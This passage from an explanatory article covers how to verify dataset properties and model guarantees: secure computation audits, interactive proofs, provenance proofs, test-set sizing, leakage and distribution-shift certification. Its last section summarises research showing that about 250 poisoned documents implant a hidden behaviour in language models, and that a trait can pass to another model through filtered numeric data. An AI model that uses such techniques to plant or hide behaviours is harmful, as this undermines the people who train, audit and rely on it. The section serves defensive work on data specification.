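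With secure computation, the company splits every number into two shares and sends one to each of two servers run by different organisations. To encode a 1, meaning "this applicant is a woman", it might send 6,100 to one server and 3,901 to the other. The shares add up to 10,001, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 10,000, but each share on its own looks random. If each server adds up its shares for all applicants, the two totals together encode the number of women. The servers compare this number with the requirement while it is still in shares. They then train the model on the same shares, and the auditor receives the verdict and the trained model.

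This establishes both claims without false acceptances or rejections, as long as the servers follow the protocol and do not pool their shares. Servers are necessary because the more efficient protocols are unsafe if the company takes part in the computation itself. The company would hold one share of the yes-or-no verdict and could flip it to turn a "no" into a "yes".

Training takes much more time and data transfer than counting. For small networks, one attestation took between 18 and 35 minutes and transferred between 229 and 1,438 gigabytes. The procedure also does not show that the records are genuine. A company could change "man" to "woman" in some of them before splitting the numbers, and if the model does not use that column, the change would not affect the model.

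In the hybrid approach, the auditor starts with inference and uses secure computation only where necessary. Companies that the classifier rejects can appeal and have the servers repeat the check. Honest companies then always pass eventually, but if the classifier wrongly accepts 5% of models, appeals don't correct those errors. Alternatively, the auditor can tune the classifier to reject only 5% of honest companies, then spot-check the companies it accepts.

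The hybrid takes little work when the required proportion is extreme, but nearly as much as secure computation when it is an even split, which a regulator is more likely to demand. If the census data must be 50% women, 87% of honest companies would have to appeal with one setting of the classifier. With the other setting, the classifier would accept 77% of the models it should reject, so the auditor would need many spot checks.

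### Interactive proofs about distributions

Retraining the model uses most of the resources that secure computation requires. A dataset buyer only needs to know whether the data have the claimed property, and establishing that may take fewer resources. In an *interactive proof*, a verifier (the buyer) can inspect a few randomly drawn records and question a prover (the seller), who knows the whole dataset but may lie. The proof should let an honest seller convince the buyer of a true claim, while giving any seller little chance of convincing the buyer of a false one.

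*Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (Du, Tankala and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier results on how much data a seller's help can save a buyer. Estimating how many of N possible values occur in a distribution takes nearly N samples without help, but a buyer can verify a seller's answer with roughly √N. For a million possible values, that is about 1,000 samples instead of nearly a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

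For some claims, such as that records are spread evenly over k values, the seller's help makes no real difference, and verification takes on the order of √k samples with or without it. A buyer with far fewer samples will usually see no value twice, whether the records are spread over all k values or only half of them. An honest seller cannot help because the buyer already knows what a uniform distribution looks like and could work out the seller's answers alone. Any protocol that needed fewer samples would therefore let the buyer test uniformity without a seller, which is provably impossible with so few samples. For the 192,000 aircraft encounters in the VerticalCAS example, √k is about 440.

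Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Statistical Properties*, show that the opposite claim is far easier to verify. A seller can prove that a distribution is *not* uniform to a buyer with a constant number of samples, however large k is. The protocol is a guessing game:

1. The buyer secretly tosses a coin. On heads, the buyer sends the seller a record drawn from the dataset, and on tails a value drawn uniformly from all k.
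2. The seller guesses which it was.
3. The buyer accepts if the guess is right.

If the data are uniform, the seller can't distinguish the two cases and is right half the time. Otherwise, the seller can guess "dataset" whenever the value is at least as common in the dataset as in a uniform distribution. The chance of being right is then ½ + ε/2, where ε is the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same set of values.

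Suppose the records are spread evenly over only half of the values. Then ε is ½, and the seller is right 75% of the time. A buyer who plays 100 rounds and accepts when at least 63 guesses are right will reach the wrong conclusion less than 1% of the time in either case. This takes at most 100 records from the dataset, whether k is a thousand or a billion.

Canonne and colleagues argue that buyers seldom want uniform data, which they could generate themselves, and that sellers will want to show that their data have interesting structure. Sellers can use the same idea to prove that two features are related, or that two sellers' datasets differ enough to be worth buying together. But dataset specifications often require data to match a target distribution. Matching the uniform distribution is a special case of this, so the √k limit applies to representativeness in general.

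The protocols also need *trusted samples*, which are records drawn at random from the seller's dataset without the seller knowing which ones the buyer has. A seller who had picked the records could recognise them in the guessing game and win every round, even with uniform data. Canonne and colleagues suggest that the seller could first commit to the dataset cryptographically, which would prevent later changes, and then release a few records from it. This is more realistic for a constant number of records than for √k, which could mean giving every prospective buyer a substantial part of the product. They do not construct such a procedure, and for the guessing game it would also have to hide from the seller which records the buyer received.

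In other settings the sensitive records belong to the buyer, who sends some of them to the seller during the game. Du and colleagues study protocols with differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect what the seller learns. They prove that if the limit is strict enough, secret coin tosses, whose advantage the guessing game depends on, bring essentially no advantage in protocols with one question and one answer. The buyer could do essentially as well by sending purely random bits.

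### Linking the data to a language model

Interactive proofs about a dataset do not show whether anyone trained a particular model on it. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) addresses this with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A trusted authority, such as a hospital, signs a dataset, and the provider of a language model proves that its model is cryptographically bound to a dataset with a valid signature. The proof does not cover the training steps, so a provider with a signed dataset could have trained on something else. *ZKPROV* leaves correct training to separate proofs, and it relies on the authority to be honest about the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) proposes proving every update, which would cover the missing steps but take a reported 17 to 31 seconds per update.

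Some users may care less about the training data than about whether the result holds for their own population. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) designs certificates that let them check this. The developer publishes the answers to every statistical query the learning algorithm made on its data, and each user checks them against a much smaller sample of their own. If the answers match, the result is valid for that user's population, even if the developer's data came from a different one.

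## What a checked dataset guarantees about the model

A company that has checked its data still needs to know how the model will perform, for example how many of next year's applications it will sort wrongly. The usual evidence is the error rate on a test set. That rate supports a guarantee only if the test set is large enough, had no influence on the model and resembles next year's applications. These conditions correspond to Wing's questions on quantity (Q1), partition (Q2) and unseen data (Q4 to Q6).

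### How many test records are enough

Let p be the model's true error rate, meaning the share of all inputs from some distribution that it gets wrong, and p̂ the error rate on n test records. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that the two differ by ε or more:

Pr( |p̂ − p| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

If the developer accepts a probability δ of being wrong, the right-hand side may be at most δ. Solving for n gives the size of the test set:

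n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

To estimate the error rate to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence, ε is 0.02 and δ is 0.05, so n is 3.689/0.0008, or about 4,600 records. With the company's 200 test records, the margin is 9.6 points. The earlier figure of 7 points came from an approximation that is usually good, whereas Hoeffding's inequality holds for every error rate and sample size.

If the same precision must hold for a group that makes up 5% of the data, a random sample needs about 92,000 records to include 4,600 members of the group. Oversampling the group, as in the earlier example of applicants over 50, requires far fewer records. With 4,600 records from the group and 4,600 from everyone else, the weighted overall rate is also within 2 points.

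Measuring fairness takes more data than measuring accuracy because it involves comparing two uncertain rates. To measure the gap between men's and women's invitation rates to within 2 points, the developer needs about 9,200 records for each group, or 18,400 in total. The formula answers only part of Q1, because it gives the number of records needed to measure a property but not the number or kind of training records that would produce a model with it.

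The calculation also assumes that the test records are independent, that they come from the distribution that defines p, and that the developer fixed the model before the test. Suppose the 200 test applications come from 100 people who each applied twice, with the same qualifications and the same result. The test then contains only as much information as 100 records, so the margin grows to 13.6 points.

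### Keeping test data out of training

*Leakage* occurs when information from the test data reaches the training process, so that test results look better than they should. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with random numbers. Its script generates 200 records with 10,000 random features each and assigns the labels at random, so no model can be expected to beat 50% accuracy on new records. The script keeps the 25 features that best match the labels, then splits the records into training and test sets and trains a model, which scores 76% on the test set. Some of the 10,000 features match the labels by chance, and because the script used the test labels when it chose features, the match extends to the test records.

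Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found reports of leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, their running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. Some of the errors changed conclusions. Several papers had reported that complex models predict civil wars far better than logistic regression, but the advantage disappeared once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage.

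Their eight types of leakage include related records on both sides of the split. One study of tissue images claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients, but trained and tested its model on different images of the same patients. The equivalent in the company's file would be a person who applied twice, so all of a person's applications belong on the same side. If the model is meant for next year's applicants, the test set should also come from a later period than the training set.

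Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured the damage from leakage on up to 2,047 datasets by comparing the AUC of a correct procedure with that of one containing a single mistake. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive record above a random negative one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect).

| Mistake | Average rise in AUC |
|---|---|
| Rescaling features before the split | at most 0.005 |
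| Choosing between models by their test results | 0.040 |
| Reporting the best of ten random seeds | 0.045 |
| Training on copies of test records, at a 10% duplication rate | 0.004 to 0.024, depending on the algorithm |
| Splitting at random when the data change over time | 0.023 |

Rescaling before the split is a textbook example of leakage, but it has little effect here. The effects of leakage also vary widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) tested target encoding, which replaces a category, such as a town, with the average label of its records. Doing this before the split raised AUC by 0.098 on one dataset and by almost nothing on another, where the AUC was already close to 1.

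Software can detect some of these mistakes by analyzing the code before anyone trains a model. Urban, Subotić and Drobnjaković extend an analysis they first published in 2024 in *Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation Against Data Leakage in Machine Learning*. They define a script as free from leakage if changing any one row of the input can alter the training data or the test data, but never both.

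Suppose a column contains 3, 9, 9 and 9. A script rescales it to the range from 0 to 1, then uses the first two rows for training and the last two for testing. This gives 0, 1 for training and 1, 1 for testing. If the first value were 9 instead of 3, all four values would be equal and the script would turn them all into 0. Changing one row alters both the training and the test data, so the script leaks. Splitting the rows before rescaling solves the problem.

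The analysis tracks which input rows each variable's values may depend on and whether an operation such as rescaling has mixed information between rows, so it does not have to try every possible file. A script passes if its training and test data come from separate, unmixed rows. Urban and colleagues prove that every passing script is free from leakage as they define it, although some harmless scripts fail. The proof covers a small model language, and their Python tool does not support every construct. On 2,111 notebooks from the competition site Kaggle, the tool found 25 real leaks with a precision of 93%.

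The proof does not rule out related records. The analysis identifies rows by position and ignores their content, so a file that lists the same applicant in two rows would pass. The analysis also permits repeated use of the test set, which the tool by Yang and colleagues flags. That tool found leakage in nearly 30% of more than 100,000 public notebooks.

More recent tools try to correct or prevent leakage. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025) is a VS Code extension that suggests repairs, some written by a language model. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (Roth, 2026) presents a library that lets developers use the validation set as often as they like but rejects a second assessment on the same test set. The library cannot stop a developer from altering features before the split or from splitting the data again in a new session. Roth has not yet tested whether it reduces errors in practice.

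### Using a test set more than once

Repeated testing on the same records is misleading because the developer keeps whichever model happened to do well on them. If 20 models guess at random and the developer tests each on the same 200 records, the best will score about 57% on average.

If the developer fixes all T models before testing any of them, a somewhat larger test set is enough:

n ≥ ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²)

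For 100 models and a 2-point margin, the formula requires about 10,400 records. But developers usually build each model in response to the last result, so later models depend on the test set and the formula no longer applies. The simplest remedy in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) is a fresh test set for every model, which takes over a million records for 100 models. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) offers a method that needs fewer records, in which an algorithm answers the developer's queries about the test set and adds noise to limit what the answers reveal.

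Researchers disagree about how much harm reusing a test set does in practice. When a team rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new version. Roth takes this as evidence of years of overuse. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) points out that models that did better on the old test set also did better on the new one. This second reading is more convincing, because the newest models had the most opportunity to adapt to the old test set, so overuse should have hurt them most. The harm also depends on the test set's size. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images, while half of Roth's datasets have fewer than about 1,900 records, and in Roth's own experiments the gain from choosing the best random seed vanished by 5,000 records.

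A company with only 1,000 applications cannot get the guarantee that 4,600 independent test records would give, however it splits its data. It could use cross-validation, which divides the data into, say, five parts and trains five models, testing each on the part left out of its training. Every record then serves as test data, but the results are not independent because the models share most of their training data. Roth found that the usual "95%" confidence intervals from cross-validation were right only 55% of the time.

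### Why trust a specification of unseen data?

Even a perfect test provides little evidence of how the model will perform on next year's applications if they come from a different distribution. The developer could specify that distribution as D, but if D rests on the same assumptions as the model (Q4), a proof based on D would repeat any mistakes in those assumptions. In *Trustworthy AI*, Wing compares this circularity to ordinary verification, where engineers also have to assume their description of the environment is correct, and sometimes revise it.

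Wing suggests two ways to address this problem. One is to check D by a different method, such as a statistical test. The company might compare its forecast with the first month of new applications. The other is to start with a specification simple enough for a person to inspect, then refine it in rounds. The company could begin with "between 30% and 70% of applicants are women". If fairness fails for some distribution within these limits, the company asks whether that distribution could occur. It tightens D if the distribution couldn't occur, and otherwise has to change the model or the property. Both approaches depend on information from outside the original dataset, so neither helps with a change that nobody has evidence of yet.

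### Fairness over many distributions

Mandal, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data*, a paper that Wing co-wrote, avoid betting on a single D. They look for a classifier that is fair over a whole class of distributions, which they obtain by giving the training records different weights. If hᵢ is 1 when the classifier invites applicant i and 0 otherwise, the gap under weights w is:

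gap(w) = | Σ_men wᵢhᵢ / Σ_men wᵢ − Σ_women wᵢhᵢ / Σ_women wᵢ |

Small changes in the records' weights can push a classifier past a fairness limit. Suppose a classifier invites 40% of the men and 40% of the women. If every weight may change by up to 10%, raising the weights of the invited men and lowering those of the invited women can move the rates to 44% and 36%. That 8-point gap exceeds the 5-point limit used earlier. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending by US defendants, Mandal and colleagues reweighted the records so that each feature's own distribution hardly changed. For a classifier produced by an existing fairness method, the reweighting raised the gap between racial groups from at most 2 points to at least 20.

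Mandal and colleagues train a classifier through a game between two algorithms. In each round, one proposes a classifier, and the other uses linear programming to find the weights on the training records that make it most unfair. The first then adjusts its proposal. The final classifier is a random mixture of the proposals. They prove that after on the order of n/ε² rounds, where n is the number of training records, the fairness gap is at most 2ε for every possible choice of weights.

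This guarantee is almost too strong to be useful. The weights may single out any one man and any one woman, so the classifier must give everyone in the training data nearly the same chance of an invitation. This is also why Wing does not ask for P to hold under all distributions.

The experiments tested a more practical requirement, in which each weight could change only by a limited fraction and each group kept its share of the total. As this limit was relaxed, the gap grew more slowly than under three other fairness methods on most of the four datasets, which had about 2,000 records each. Accuracy on the original distribution fell by at most 5–10%. These results are measurements rather than proofs, because the experiments used only 5 or 10 rounds of the fairness game, whereas n/ε² is 400,000 for 1,000 records and ε = 0.05. Reweighting also cannot represent kinds of applicants that are missing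 from the training data.

### Certifying a model or refusing to

The company will usually have next year's applications before it has recruiters' decisions on them. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, use such unlabelled records to test whether a guarantee carries over. Their learning algorithm receives labelled records from a training distribution 𝒟 and unlabelled ones from a new distribution 𝒟′. It either accepts and outputs a classifier, or rejects. Two conditions must each hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

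- **Soundness:** if the algorithm accepts, its classifier is wrong on at most a fraction ε of 𝒟′.
- **Completeness:** if the features have the same distribution in 𝒟′ as in 𝒟, the algorithm accepts.

Without the completeness requirement, an algorithm could satisfy soundness by always refusing. Soundness must hold for any distribution of the features in 𝒟′, so the developer does not have to rely on a forecast of next year's applicants.

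One version of the algorithm compares *moments*, which are averages of features and of their products, up to some degree k. If the moments of the training data and the new data differ too much, it rejects. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training data and classifies records by the polynomial's sign. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If enough moments match, a polynomial that fits the training data well also fits the new data.

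The guarantee covers only narrow classes of models. The simplest is the halfspace, a weighted score with a threshold, such as "invite if 2 × years of experience + 3 × level of degree exceeds 12". The others are intersections of halfspaces, decision trees and shallow logical formulas. The features in the training data must also follow a convenient distribution, such as a normal distribution or independent fair coin tosses. Real job applications do not. The number of moments also grows quickly, and 50 features have more than 316,000 up to degree 4. Klivans and colleagues prove that certification takes exponential time for some other classes, even though faster algorithms exist for ordinary learning.

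The basic guarantee also assumes that the same rule labels the old and new data. If recruiters start to value different qualifications, the applicants' features may look the same, and the algorithm may accept a model that is now often wrong. A more general version allows for this, but its error bound includes a term λ, the smallest combined error on old and new data that any single classifier in the class can achieve. Nobody can measure λ without labels for the new data, and the paper proves that no algorithm can avoid this dependence.

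The original definition requires acceptance only if the features' distribution has not changed, so an algorithm may reject harmless changes. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) gives algorithms that must accept a wider range of new distributions. For intersections of halfspaces, the algorithm only needs to check that not too many new records lie close to the model's decision boundary, where small errors in the boundary matter. The paper also separates training from testing, so a customer could run the test on a model that someone else trained.

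*Relatively Smart* (Dughmi and Pour, 2026) shows that a model can be accurate before anyone can certify it. For example, a million possible inputs might all have the same label except for at most 1,000. If all inputs are equally likely, a classifier that always predicts the most common label in its training data has an expected error of around 0.1%, even after a single labelled example. But it would do badly if the exceptions made up most of the actual inputs. Ruling this out takes on the order of 1,000 unlabelled records, the square root of a million. The same square-root limit applies to dataset buyers who test for uniformity.

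### What proportions and content checks miss

These guarantees concern average error, which can be low even if a model behaves badly in rare cases. If an attacker's trigger phrase appears in one input in 100,000, a random test set of 4,600 has a 95% chance of not containing it.

Limiting the proportion of unvetted documents in a dataset may not prevent such attacks. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted harmful documents in the training data of language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 documents were enough to implant a hidden behaviour in models of every size, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. In a dataset of 250 million documents, 250 are one in a million, and they would be an even smaller proportion of a larger dataset, so they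 could pass a very strict percentage limit. A specification would have to limit their absolute number, which requires a way to recognise them.

Inspecting a dataset's content may also fail to reveal what a model can learn from it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and trained another model on the rest. The second model acquired the preference, even though a reader of the training data would have found only numbers. The researchers did not observe the effect when the two models were built on different base models.

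Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, later found that small changes, such as paraphrasing the prompts, usually suppressed the effect. They traced it to a few places in the text where models with different traits would have continued differently. The same numbers can therefore be harmless for one model but not for another, so a specification for generated data should state which model produced the data and which model will learn from it.
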